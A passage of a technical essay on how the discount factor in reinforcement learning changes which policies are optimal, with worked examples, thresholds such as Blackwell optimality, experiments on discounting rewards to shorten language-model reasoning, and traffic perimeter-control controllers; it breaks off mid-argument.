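Sometimes the designer wants the return to depend on timing. Sutton and Barto describe a version of the pole-balancing task in which the controller receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 at all other times. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 10 gives a return of −0.91 and a fall at step 200 gives −0.14, so the controller does better the longer it keeps the pole up. Without discounting, every fall gives a return of −1, so a controller that can't prevent the fall doesn't improve its return by delaying it.

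Changing the sign of a reward can alter the objective, as it does in the guard's game. Under the original reward, the guard receives 0 whether it lets the intruder in at step 10 or step 50. For comparison, Adalat and colleagues also trained agents on handwritten rewards, which give the guard −1 when the intruder arrives and +1 if the episode ends without an arrival. With γ below one, a guard that can't stop the intruder now does better by slowing it down.

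Postponing a loss is more troubling when the loss grows in the meantime. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about timing in biology, economics and machine learning, states that in general an agent should postpone a loss for as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. At γ = 0.99, the break-even growth rate is about 1.01 percent per step. Suppose an agent must make a repair by step 60, and the repair loses it 1 unit of reward at step 1 and 0.5 percent more with each step it waits. At step 60 the loss is 1.34 units, but its discounted value is only 0.74. The discounted agent therefore waits and loses a third more reward, while an undiscounted agent makes the repair at once.

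If there is no deadline and the loss always grows more slowly than the break-even rate, the agent never takes the loss. *Why wait?* compares this to runaway debt. Waiting for a while and then taking the loss makes sense only if the loss grows more slowly than the break-even rate at first and faster later. Many people instead accept a larger loss now to get it over with, which an agent that discounts all its rewards at one constant rate would never do.

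A fixed horizon of H steps creates a similar problem even without discounting. If the agent can delay a penalty past step H, the return doesn't include it.

Delayed penalties are also weak deterrents. Suppose an action earns 1 unit now but makes a failure inevitable k steps later. A penalty p for the failure deters the agent only if γ^k·p is greater than 1, so p must exceed 1/γ^k. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 1.1 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.8 for 60 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds that the required penalty also grows exponentially with the delay in a continuous-time example, where the system can either settle in a safe position or fall off a shelf. A discount factor closer to one reduces the problem, since at γ = 0.999 a delay of 1,000 steps needs a penalty of only about 2.7.

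Discounting costs can make an agent avoid its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The agent can move one position left or right at each step. At position 0, it can also stay in place forever by pushing against the end of the row, at a cost of 1 per step. Walking to the goal costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, and nothing after that. Without discounting, the walk costs 15 and the cost of staying grows without limit, so the best policy is to walk. At γ = 0.9, the walk costs 11.4 and staying forever costs only 10, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

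In this example the agent stays put at any discount factor below about 0.916. If it instead earned +1 at the goal and received no penalties, staying would earn nothing and the direct route would be best at every discount factor between 0 and 1. A designer therefore needs to check whether the agent is collecting rewards or avoiding penalties before assuming that discounting encourages speed.

Many tasks combine rewards and penalties. A traffic controller might earn 1 unit for each completed trip and lose 1 for each collision. If it completes an extra trip at step 10 by causing a collision at step 60, its undiscounted return doesn't change, but at γ = 0.99 its return rises by 0.36. One response is to discount the rewards and penalties differently. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns one set of values for its rewards and another for its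 violations of rules. From the actions with the best violation value, it selects the one with the highest expected reward. For tasks that end, the paper recommends γ = 1 for the violation values, so that a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight. The agent can still use a lower discount factor for its rewards, so that it prefers early completions without also preferring late violations.

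## When does the preference for speed cost completions?

Suppose the traffic controller has two plans for its ten trips. The quick plan completes eight trips at step 10 and never completes the other two. The thorough plan completes all ten at step 40. Their returns are 8γ^9 and 10γ^39, so the thorough plan has the higher return only if

$$\gamma^{30} > 0.8$$

The agent completes all ten trips only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.9926. At γ = 0.99, the quick plan's return is 7.31 and the thorough plan's is 6.76, so the agent chooses the quick plan and abandons two trips. At γ = 0.995, the returns are 7.65 and 8.22, so it chooses the thorough plan and completes all ten.

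The same calculation applies to similar choices. If the quick plan loses a fraction f of the completions and delivers the rest d steps sooner, the thorough plan has the higher discounted return when γ^d is greater than 1−f. The table gives the value γ must exceed.

| Completions lost by the quick plan | 3 steps saved | 30 steps saved | 300 steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.928 | 0.9926 | 0.99926 |
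| 5 percent | 0.983 | 0.9983 | 0.99983 |
| 1 percent | 0.9967 | 0.99967 | 0.999967 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent trades away 20 percent of its completions to finish thirty steps sooner, but does not trade away 5 percent to finish three steps sooner.

### Two kinds of threshold

The critical discount factor of a task is the value above which any policy that is optimal with discounting is also optimal without it. For the choice between the quick and thorough plans, it is 0.9926. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) gives a two-step example. If the agent goes left, it earns 0.5 at each step. If it goes right, it earns nothing at the first step and 2 at the second. Going right earns more in total, but the discounted returns are 0.5 + 0.5γ for left and 2γ for right. These are equal at γ = 1/3, so below that value the agent goes left and earns a total of 1 instead of 2.

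The statistician David Blackwell introduced a related idea in 1962, now called Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself, excluding 1. The thorough plan is Blackwell-optimal because it is the better plan at every γ between 0.9926 and 1. The quick plan is not, although it is optimal at γ = 0.99.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as a value above which every policy that maximises discounted return is also Blackwell-optimal. It can be higher than the critical discount factor, because among policies with equal undiscounted return, a Blackwell-optimal policy must also have the highest discounted return at discount factors close to 1.

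For example, an even plan might complete all ten trips at step 20, while a split plan completes five at step 1 and five at step 41. Both complete ten trips, so neither is a mistake by the undiscounted standard, and the critical discount factor is 0. The completion times add up to 200 for the even plan and 210 for the split plan, so the even plan has the higher return when γ is close enough to one. But at γ = 0.99 the split plan has the higher return, 8.35 against 8.26, because stronger discounting gives more weight to the five immediate completions. The even plan has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.995, which is the Blackwell discount factor here. That threshold matters only if the designer wants the smallest sum of completion times as well as all ten trips completed.

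### Why a threshold exists

Take a task with a finite horizon and a finite number of policies. Let c_t stand for the expected reward at step t under one of the policies. Discounting changes the weight of that reward but not its size, so the expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = c_1 + c_2\gamma + c_3\gamma^2 + \dots + c_H\gamma^{H-1}$$

This is a polynomial in γ of degree at most H−1, and so is the difference between the expected returns of any two policies. Unless that difference is zero everywhere, it has at most H−1 roots, so which policy has the higher expected return can change at most H−1 times as γ rises from 0 to 1. For the quick and thorough plans, the difference is 8γ^9 − 10γ^39, and its only root strictly between 0 and 1 is at about 0.9926.

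A finite set of policies has finitely many pairs, so there is a largest root below one among all the pairs. For γ between that root and one, no two policies swap order, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal as γ approaches one. Because polynomials are continuous, it is also optimal at γ = 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for any finite set of policies, even one that excludes the best policy for the task. This matters for language models because a given model may be unable to represent that policy.

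Grand-Clément and Petrik describe the corresponding argument for tasks without a time limit, where the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials and again has a finite number of roots. The argument requires finite numbers of states and actions, and it compares policies that always take the same action in the same state. Without a time limit, the undiscounted total may be infinite, so the result concerns the average reward per step.

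With infinitely many policies, there may be no threshold. Suppose an agent has one adjustable setting, x, between 0 and 0.5. It reaches its goal at step 1 with probability x, at step 2 with probability 1 − x − x², and otherwise fails. Its total chance of success is 1 − x², which is highest at x = 0. Its discounted return is x + γ(1 − x − x²), which is highest at some x above zero whenever γ is below one. Any discounting therefore lowers the chance of success, although at γ = 0.99 only by about 26 in a million.

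The policies of a neural network also vary continuously, so this gap in the argument affects real training. Ayoub and colleagues address it by considering the model as it would be used after training, always selecting the most probable next token. With a limited vocabulary and response length, there are only finitely many such policies, so a threshold exists for them.

### Success first, then speed

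Ayoub and colleagues also work out what a Blackwell-optimal policy does when the agent has a single goal and the episode ends as soon as it succeeds or fails. Let p be the probability of success within the horizon, and L the average number of steps in the successful episodes. They show that

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr] + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$$

This is the previous section's approximation for discount factors close to one, applied to a single goal, with a limit on the error R. In a 100-step task, the limit is 0.005 at γ = 0.999 but 0.49 at γ = 0.99. The larger limit is too loose to be useful because the return can't exceed 1.

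As before, a difference in p outweighs any difference in time once γ is close enough to one, so time matters only between policies with the same p. The bound on R makes this rigorous, because the error shrinks in proportion to (1−γ)², while the time term shrinks only in proportion to 1−γ. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest success probability and, among the policies that achieve it, the shortest average successful episode.

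The paper's three-policy example shows both effects. The careful and slow policies always reach the goal in three or four steps, but the careful one takes the longer route less often. The third policy takes a risky shortcut that reaches the goal at step 2 with probability p and otherwise fails. The paper leaves the probabilities as symbols, and the table uses p = 0.9.

| γ | Careful (3.1 steps) | Slow (3.9 steps) | Risky shortcut (2 steps) | Best |
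|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.712 | 0.625 | 0.765 | Risky shortcut |
| 0.95 | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.855 | Careful |
| 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.891 | Careful |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Careful and slow tie |

The careful policy beats the slow one at every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but it beats the shortcut only when γ is above about 0.908. If the shortcut succeeded 99 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, that threshold would rise to about 0.991. The less a shortcut lowers the success rate for a given saving of time, the closer γ must be to 1 for the agent to prefer the careful policy.

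Ayoub and colleagues argue from the theorem that accuracy and brevity don't conflict until responses become shorter than the problem allows. This is right for the ideal policy, but the theorem doesn't show how much shorter responses can get. If the most accurate policy needs 2,000 tokens, the Blackwell-optimal policy needs them too. The theorem also covers only successful episodes. A wrong answer earns 0 whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000, so discounting creates no direct incentive to shorten wrong answers.

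### How close to one the threshold can be

The thresholds in the examples so far range from 1/3 to 0.995, but no single value is safe for every task. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) illustrates this with a task that never ends. The agent can stay where it is and earn a small reward ε (epsilon) at every step, or walk k steps to a place where it earns 1 at every step. Staying has the higher discounted return whenever ε is greater than γ^k. If ε is 0.01, the threshold above which the agent prefers to walk is 0.955 for a distance of 100 steps, 0.9954 for 1,000 and 0.99954 for 10,000. A designer who doesn't know the distance can't be certain that γ is high enough.

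Denis also points out that a γ above the threshold may not be enough if the agent's solution is only approximately optimal. At γ = 0.993, slightly above the threshold for the two traffic plans, the thorough plan has a return of 7.60 and the quick plan 7.51. A learning algorithm that stops within 2 percent of the best return might therefore settle on the quick plan and lose a fifth of the trips.

In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how long the planning range, 1/(1−γ), may need to be in the worst case. The limits depend on the number of states, the size of the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They apply to two-player games with no time limit, which include one-agent decision problems as a special case. The paper cites earlier constructions with n states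 in which the range has to be on the order of 2^(n/3), so adding three states can double it, and 60 states can require about a million steps. The number of states alone doesn't set a limit, because even in a tiny task, two policies can be arbitrarily close in value if the rewards or probabilities differ by small enough amounts.

Guarantees that hold for every task are too cautious to use for setting the discount factor. Ayoub and colleagues adapt a method from Grand-Clément and Petrik to calculate a discount factor that is certain to be high enough. For a task with only ten states (counting the same situation at two different times as two states), no randomness, a single starting point and rewards of 0 or 1, their formula gives about 1 − 10^−154. The standard number format on computers rounds this to one. The true threshold may be far lower, but finding it requires knowing which policies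 are available and how they perform.

### A discount factor that limits the loss

A designer can get a more practical answer by accepting a small loss of success. Adalat and colleagues give a rule for tasks in which the reward arrives when the agent succeeds and the episode can end early. If the designer wants the expected return to be within ξ (xi) of the success probability for every policy, it is enough to choose

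$$\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}$$

The rule holds because any success comes within H steps, so discounting removes at most a fraction 1−γ^H of the reward.

It also ensures that the agent gives up at most a fraction ξ of the best possible success probability for speed. The success probability of the discounted optimum is at least as high as its return, which is at least as high as the return of the most reliable policy. The most reliable policy's return is at least 1−ξ times its success probability. The table gives the required discount factors.

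| Largest accepted loss, ξ | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99895 | 0.999895 |
| 0.05 | 0.99949 | 0.999949 |
| 0.01 | 0.99990 | 0.999990 |

For small ξ, the planning range must be about H/ξ steps. A designer who accepts a 5 percent loss in a 100-step task needs a range of about 2,000 steps, 20 times the length of the task. This is much stricter than the common choice of a range about as long as the episode. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the rule guarantees only that the loss is at most 63 percent. Adalat and colleagues used both 0.99 and 1 in their experiments, and for a 256-step game, the rule at 0.99 guarantees only that the loss is at most 92 percent.

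The actual loss is usually smaller, because the worst case requires both a reliable policy that succeeds only at the deadline and an alternative that succeeds almost immediately. The rule is convenient because the designer needs to know only the horizon. If the reward always arrives at the same final step, the rule is unnecessary because discounting doesn't change how the policies rank.

The same reasoning works for several completions. In the traffic example, discounting favours fewer trips most strongly when the choice is between completing nine trips at step 1 and ten at step 60. The agent prefers ten if 10γ^59 is greater than 9, so any γ above about 0.9982 guarantees that it completes all ten whenever some plan can do so for certain. With 1,000 trips, the same guarantee requires a γ above about 0.99998.

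### Loops that discounting makes attractive

The previous rule relies on completion rewards. If steps are penalised, the agent may prefer to stay in a loop that never reaches the goal, as in the row of six positions in the previous section. Tessler and Mannor show this in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, except in a puddle, where a step gives −0.5. The best total is −6.5, but when the discount factor is below about 0.7, the agent prefers to stay in the puddle, where it collects a total of −11. Raising the discount factor above this threshold solves the problem.

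Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ may not help when the agent can return to earlier states. Their example has two ordinary states, an exit and no time limit. In state 1, the agent receives a reward of −1 whether it stays or moves to state 2. In state 2, it receives −1 if it exits or γ if it returns to state 1.

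Starting from state 1, an agent that leaves as soon as possible gets an undiscounted total reward of −2. An agent that keeps moving between the two states loses 1−γ on each round, so its undiscounted total falls without limit. With discounting, each reward for returning to state 1 cancels the penalty for the next move, leaving only the first penalty. The loop therefore has a return of −1, while leaving has a return of −1−γ, so an agent that maximises discounted return loops forever at any γ between 0 and 1.

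This is consistent with the existence of a threshold, because the reward in the example changes with γ. As the designer raises γ, the agent loses less by staying in the loop, so it never has enough reason to leave. If the reward for returning to state 1 is fixed at 0.99, leaving becomes optimal when γ is above about 0.9967. With a fixed reward of 0.999, the threshold is about 0.9997. Every fixed reward below 1 has a threshold, but no single γ is high enough for all of them.

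Yin and colleagues also derive a general upper limit on how much total return an agent can lose by learning with discounting. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the agent has a finite number of actions and that its training data covers whatever any policy might encounter. One part of the limit is proportional to the length of the longest possible episode times 1−γ, and better learning doesn't reduce it. With a deadline, this part is finite and shrinks to zero as γ approaches one. If episodes can go on forever, it is infinite, so the method can't rule out a large loss, but this isn't evidence that one occurs.

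Loops alone don't cause the problem either. Yin and colleagues prove that discounting preserves the order of all policies if nothing is random, every step has the same negative reward and the exit has a value of zero. A maze with a reward of −1 per step meets these conditions, so a shorter route has a higher return at every γ. The puddle and the two-state example don't meet them, because their rewards vary from step to step. Yin and colleagues suggest correcting the order by changing the exit's value. In their example, an exit value of 2/γ raises the return from leaving to −1+γ, which is higher than the return from looping.

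### Shorter reasoning in language models

Ayoub and colleagues tested whether discounting would shorten the reasoning of language models without making them less accurate. They used GRPO to train four models, with and without discounting. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, they used the GSM8K collection of grade-school problems and the harder MATH collection. They trained the larger Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4 on part of the DeepScaleR collection, then evaluated them on four other mathematics tests.

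The researchers discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and they counted only the tokens that the model spent on reasoning. If K is the number of those tokens, the reward for a response was

$$\gamma^{K} \times \text{(correctness reward)} + \text{(formatting reward)}$$

The formatting reward encouraged the model to mark its reasoning and final answer clearly. This reward was not discounted for length, so the model had no incentive to leave out the markers. Discounting also gives correct responses of different lengths different rewards, so a group of all-correct responses can produce nonzero advantages.

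The researchers also found that a model could collapse if it changed too quickly, learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. To prevent this, they penalised large departures from a reference model, which they updated during training. Discounted models also produced fewer tokens and so got less training. Where this affected the comparison, the researchers adjusted the number of responses per question to make the total number of tokens similar.

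They chose γ by trial, selecting the run with the shortest responses from the discounted runs that were at least as accurate as the undiscounted run on the training problems. They suggest finding this value with a bisection search, which lowers γ from one until accuracy begins to fall and then narrows the interval. The table shows the results on the test problems. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly on its first attempt, and length is the average number of tokens per response.

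| Test | Model | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 | −22% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 | −13% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 | −22% |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
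| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 | −21% |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 | −22% |
| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Minerva | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 | −16% |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |
| Olympiad | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 | −14% |

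Responses became 13 to 43 percent shorter across all twelve comparisons, and accuracy fell in three. Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.25 percentage points on MATH, and on Olympiad Phi-4 lost 1.24 points and Qwen2.5 14B lost 0.37. These losses are small compared with the reductions in length, but Olympiad is the only test on which both larger models became less accurate.

The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable, because they average three training runs and ten evaluations of each trained model. They show almost no change in accuracy. This is less surprising given that the selection rule excluded every discount factor that reduced training accuracy. The test accuracies are still a separate check, and they suggest that the savings didn't depend on a lucky training score. The researchers had also tuned the other training settings for the undiscounted models, which if anything favoured those models.

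The large gains on AMC and AIME are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and each model answered them five times, so Phi-4's increase from 14.00 to 19.33 percent is a change from 21 to 29 correct answers out of 150. Repeated answers to the same 30 questions also provide less information than answers to 150 different ones.

The theorem doesn't predict such gains either. The undiscounted optimum has the highest possible accuracy, so a discounted optimum can't be more accurate. If the gains are real, the undiscounted training probably didn't reach its optimum, or the shorter reasoning worked better on unfamiliar problems. Ayoub and colleagues leave the second possibility for future work.

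When a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, was trained on GSM8K with a range of discount factors (γ), lower values reliably shortened its responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. The safe range for γ depends on how many tokens the model can save. On AMC, Phi-4's responses were 418 tokens shorter on average with discounting. At γ = 0.999, saving that many tokens on every response would offset the loss of about a third of the correct answers. γ would have to be above about 0.99998 to keep the model from giving up even 1 percent of its correct answers for the same saving.

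The researchers also tried discounting the whole response, including the formatting and the final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percent. The model sometimes left out the markers that the automatic checker needed, or shortened the answer itself, for example by dropping zeros from a large number.

These errors lower the discounted return. Dropping three tokens at γ = 0.999 would raise the discounted reward by 0.3 percent, but a wrong answer loses all of it. The model seems to have learned to write less in general, even where doing so causes mistakes. A discount factor above the critical value can't prevent such mistakes, because the critical value applies to an optimal policy, and a model in training isn't optimal.

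### Evidence from other length penalties

Several papers from 2026 show how easily a preference for brevity can reduce accuracy. They study other ways of rewarding short reasoning and don't repeat the experiments of Ayoub and colleagues.

The reward closest to discounting is 1 minus a small penalty per token for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. When the penalty per token is 1−γ and the response is short, this reward is nearly γ^K. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often makes models less accurate. One of the two causes it identifies is that the penalty does not match the difficulty of the question.

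*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how penalising length affects accuracy. A penalty on the length of the whole response shortened reasoning by more than 56 percent on average, but accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell by 3.9 percent. A fixed penalty for each reasoning step severely reduced performance on the difficult AIME problems. The paper's own method, which penalises some steps more than others, cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens, or about 25 percent, with no loss of accuracy. That reduction is similar to those of Ayoub and colleagues, while the 56 percent reduction was large enough to lower accuracy.

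These responses are also several times longer than those in the discounting experiments, where the average length never exceeded 1,264 tokens. A discount factor that worked there could reduce accuracy in a model that reasons for longer, because the same γ removes a larger share of the reward when a correct answer is longer.

Even the best length may depend on how people use the answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several penalties at different strengths, across three models and two kinds of task. As responses became longer, the accuracy of a single sampled answer rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the model's most common answer kept rising. Longer reasoning moved the typical answer towards the correct one but also made individual answers more scattered. Shorter reasoning may therefore help someone who samples one answer but hurt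 someone who takes a majority vote over many. This might help explain why shorter reasoning sometimes improved accuracy for Ayoub and colleagues. The explanation is at best partial, though, because their models always chose the most probable token when tested, which removes most of the scatter.

The same study found that the best penalty strength varied between methods and models, which fits the theory that the critical discount factor depends on the task and the available policies. The critical discount factor also varies between questions. Ayoub and colleagues define a common threshold for a finite set of questions as the highest individual threshold, so one demanding question can determine the safe γ for the whole set. The alternative is to adjust the incentive for each question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does this by sampling a group of responses and comparing the accuracy of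 the shorter half with that of the longer half. The model earns a reward for length on that question if the longer responses are more accurate, for brevity if the shorter ones are, and for neither if there is no clear difference.

Discounting a correctness reward penalises length only when the answer is correct, because a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The model therefore can't increase its reward by shortening a wrong answer, as it could if every token were penalised. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that training is more stable when a length penalty applies only to correct answers, and describes the reason as an open question.

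## Does discounting trip completions minimise travel time?

Traffic engineers usually judge a control method by the total time in system, which is the number of steps each trip spends under way, summed over all trips. A controller can't observe a vehicle's travel time until the trip ends, so designers often reward it for something it can observe sooner. *HumanLight* (Vlachogiannis, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists queue length, waiting time, speed and throughput among the substitutes. Several controllers for whole city districts use discounted throughput, where throughput is the number of trips completed at each step.

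Discounted completions are a good substitute for total travel time if every trip finishes within the episode and γ is close enough to one. The district controllers described below use lower discount factors, so maximising discounted completions may not minimise travel time.

### How perimeter control works

As an empty district fills with vehicles, they complete more trips per minute until their number reaches a critical value. Above that value, they obstruct each other and the completion rate falls, reaching zero at gridlock. Engineers call the curve relating the completion rate to the number of vehicles the macroscopic fundamental diagram. Perimeter control uses traffic signals on the district's boundary to keep the number of vehicles inside close to the critical value. Drivers may wait longer at the boundary, but together they complete more trips.

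Zhou and Gayah, in *Model-Free Perimeter Metering Control for Two-Region Urban Networks Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a city centre and the region around it. The completion rate in the outer region follows a curve measured in Yokohama, which peaks at 8,241 vehicles. The centre uses a smaller version of the curve, which peaks at 4,120. The simulated morning peak starts with 6,000 vehicles in the outer region and 5,000 in the centre, so the centre is already congested while the outer region still has room. Once a minute, the controller sets the share of vehicles that may cross the boundary in each direction, between 10 and 90 percent. Without control, the centre keeps filling and its completion rate keeps falling.

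Congestion can also spread outwards. In Zhou and Gayah's seven-region model (*A Scalable Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Perimeter Metering Control Method*), a region can accept less flow as it approaches gridlock, so vehicles bound for it have to stay in neighbouring regions.

### Total time depends on when trips finish

Let A_t stand for the number of trips that have started by step t, with N_t again the number completed. The number under way during step t is A_t − N_{t−1}. Adding this up over the episode gives

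$$\text{Total time} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} A_t - \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} N_t$$

If the controller doesn't affect when people set out, the first sum is fixed. Minimising total time therefore means maximising the sum of the cumulative counts at every step before the last. The final count, N_H, doesn't appear in the formula, although it alone determines the undiscounted return.

In the example with ten trips and 60 steps, the first sum is 600. The cumulative counts add up to 545 for policy A and 0 for policy B, and subtracting them from 600 gives the same totals as before, 55 and 600 steps. A policy can have a higher final count and still have a longer total time. If an agent completes nine trips at step 1 and does not complete the tenth within the episode, the total time is 69 steps. Policy B completes one more trip but takes 600 steps. This comparison leaves out any time the tenth trip takes after step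 60, so an engineer who cares about that time should extend the episode until the network is empty.

A trip that finishes at step t is counted at every step from t to H − 1, so it adds H − t to the sum. A completion's weight in total time therefore falls linearly with t. The table compares these weights with those in the discounted return, with each column scaled so that a completion at step 1 has weight 1.

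| Completion at step | Total time | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 31 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 46 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If all trips finish within the episode, adding the same amount to every weight doesn't change which policy is best, so only the differences between the weights in each column matter. At γ = 0.99 the weights fall almost linearly. At γ = 0.95 they fall steeply at first and then level off, so a delay early in the episode reduces the return far more than the same delay near the end.

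The two measures still agree if one policy's cumulative count is never below the other's. That policy's total time is then no longer, and its return is no lower at any discount factor. This follows from the summation formula in an earlier section, where the discounted return is a weighted sum of the same counts. The measures can disagree only if the two cumulative curves cross.

Perimeter control can make the cumulative completion curves of two plans cross, because it may delay some trips now to speed up traffic later. Suppose ten drivers want to enter a district and each step is a minute. An open plan lets them all in at once. Three finish at step 5, and the other seven sit in a jam until step 40. A metered plan holds drivers at the boundary, and all ten finish at step 20. Total time is 295 minutes under the open plan and 200 under the metered one. At γ = 0.95 the metered plan has the higher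 return, 3.77 against 3.39. At γ = 0.8 the open plan has the higher return, 1.23 against 0.14, because the seven late completions have almost no weight. The two returns are equal at about γ = 0.936.

### What published controllers optimise

Zhou and Gayah trained two agents on their two-region network in one-hour episodes. The continuous agent can choose any permitted share of vehicles at each boundary and has γ = 0.95. The discrete agent can only raise or lower each share by 10 percentage points or leave it unchanged, and has γ = 0.8. Both receive a reward proportional to the number of trips completed in the last minute, with a large penalty for gridlock.

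The paper states that maximising completed trips is equivalent to minimising total travel time, and describes the expected return as the expected number of trips completed. With discounting, the return measures neither the number of completed trips nor total travel time. A completion in the last minute has a weight of 0.05 for the continuous agent and about two millionths for the discrete one.

One of their tests shows that the number of completions doesn't determine travel time. They extended the simulation to three hours, using the trained continuous agent for the first hour and no restrictions after that. The network had almost emptied by the end, so every method completed the same number of trips. But the cumulative count rose faster with the trained agent than without control, and the area between the two curves is the travel time saved, as they note.

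The trained agents nevertheless performed well in the one-hour tests. Zhou and Gayah compared them with model predictive control, which uses a traffic model to plan the next 20 minutes and revises the plan every minute. The continuous agent completed about as many trips as model predictive control, without receiving the traffic model. Its total travel time was also about the same when the network started with up to 10 percent more vehicles than in training, but worse when the network started with fewer. The discrete agent completed fewer trips than either, but more than were completed without control.

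Even with γ = 0.8, the agent learned to hold vehicles back, probably because the centre was already above its critical number when the episode began. Keeping vehicles out could then raise the completion rate within minutes, so the agent didn't have to wait long for the benefit. A district that only becomes congested after half an hour would be a harder test.

The gap between the two agents is weak evidence about the effect of discounting. Zhou and Gayah attribute it to the continuous agent's finer control, but the agents also used different learning algorithms and discount factors. They didn't search systematically for the best settings, so there is no reason to think either value of γ was the best choice.

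Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) build on this work in *Antifragile perimeter control* to handle disruptions such as sudden demand or closed lanes. Their episodes last three hours, with a decision every three minutes and γ = 0.90. The reward again counts completed trips, but it also penalises abrupt changes in the signals. Another term rewards the agent for moving the district towards its critical number of vehicles and penalises it for exceeding that number, which encourages it to leave some spare capacity.

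Sun and colleagues judged the results by total time, because two runs can end with the same number of completed trips but differ in the time spent. This matters especially in their simulation, where there is little new demand in the last hour and the network has time to empty. They compared their agent with one based on Zhou and Gayah's design. As demand in the centre grew, their agent's total time was 10.7 percent lower on average and 27.6 percent lower at the largest disruption. When the centre lost capacity instead, the reductions were 18.5 and 41.9 percent.

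The extra reward for spare capacity seems to explain little of this. At the largest loss of capacity, adding it reduced total time by 3 percent, from 78.4 million to 75.9 million vehicle-seconds. Making the reward a hundred times stronger increased total time to 95.7 million. Most of the improvement probably came from other changes, such as telling the agent how quickly the number of vehicles was rising or falling. The comparison doesn't test discounting, because both agents used the same γ.

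*Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control* (Hu and Ma, 2023) combines boundary signals with signals on motorway ramps. Its agents act every 30 seconds and use a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Each agent's reward is the number of trips completed in the last interval, minus a constant.

Discount factors from different controllers aren't directly comparable, because a step can last from 30 seconds to three minutes. Converted to a one-minute step, Sun and colleagues' 0.90 is about 0.965 and Hu and Ma's 0.99 is about 0.980. Both discount less per minute than Zhou and Gayah's continuous agent at 0.95.

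| Controller | Step | Simulated period | γ | Planning range | (1−γ)H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Gayah, continuous | 60 seconds | 1 hour | 0.95 | 20 minutes | 3 |
| Zhou and Gayah, discrete | 60 seconds | 1 hour | 0.8 | 5 minutes | 12 |
| Sun and colleagues | 180 seconds | 3 hours | 0.90 | 30 minutes | 6 |
| Hu and Ma | 30 seconds | 3-hour peak | 0.99 | 50 minutes | At least 3.6 |

If starting times are fixed and every trip finishes, maximising discounted completions approximately minimises total travel time when the value in the last column is much smaller than 1. All four values are 3 or more, so the approximation does not hold for any of these controllers.

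### An error in the argument for counting completions

Let c_i be the number of trips completed in interval i, and C_i the number completed by the end of that interval. To justify their reward, Hu and Ma show that minimising average travel time is approximately the same as maximising the sum of the cumulative counts, C_i. This agrees with the formula for total time above.

They then replace each cumulative count with the number of completions in a single interval and treat the two sums as equal. This step isn't valid. The cumulative count C_i includes the completions from all earlier intervals, so with M intervals the correct relation is

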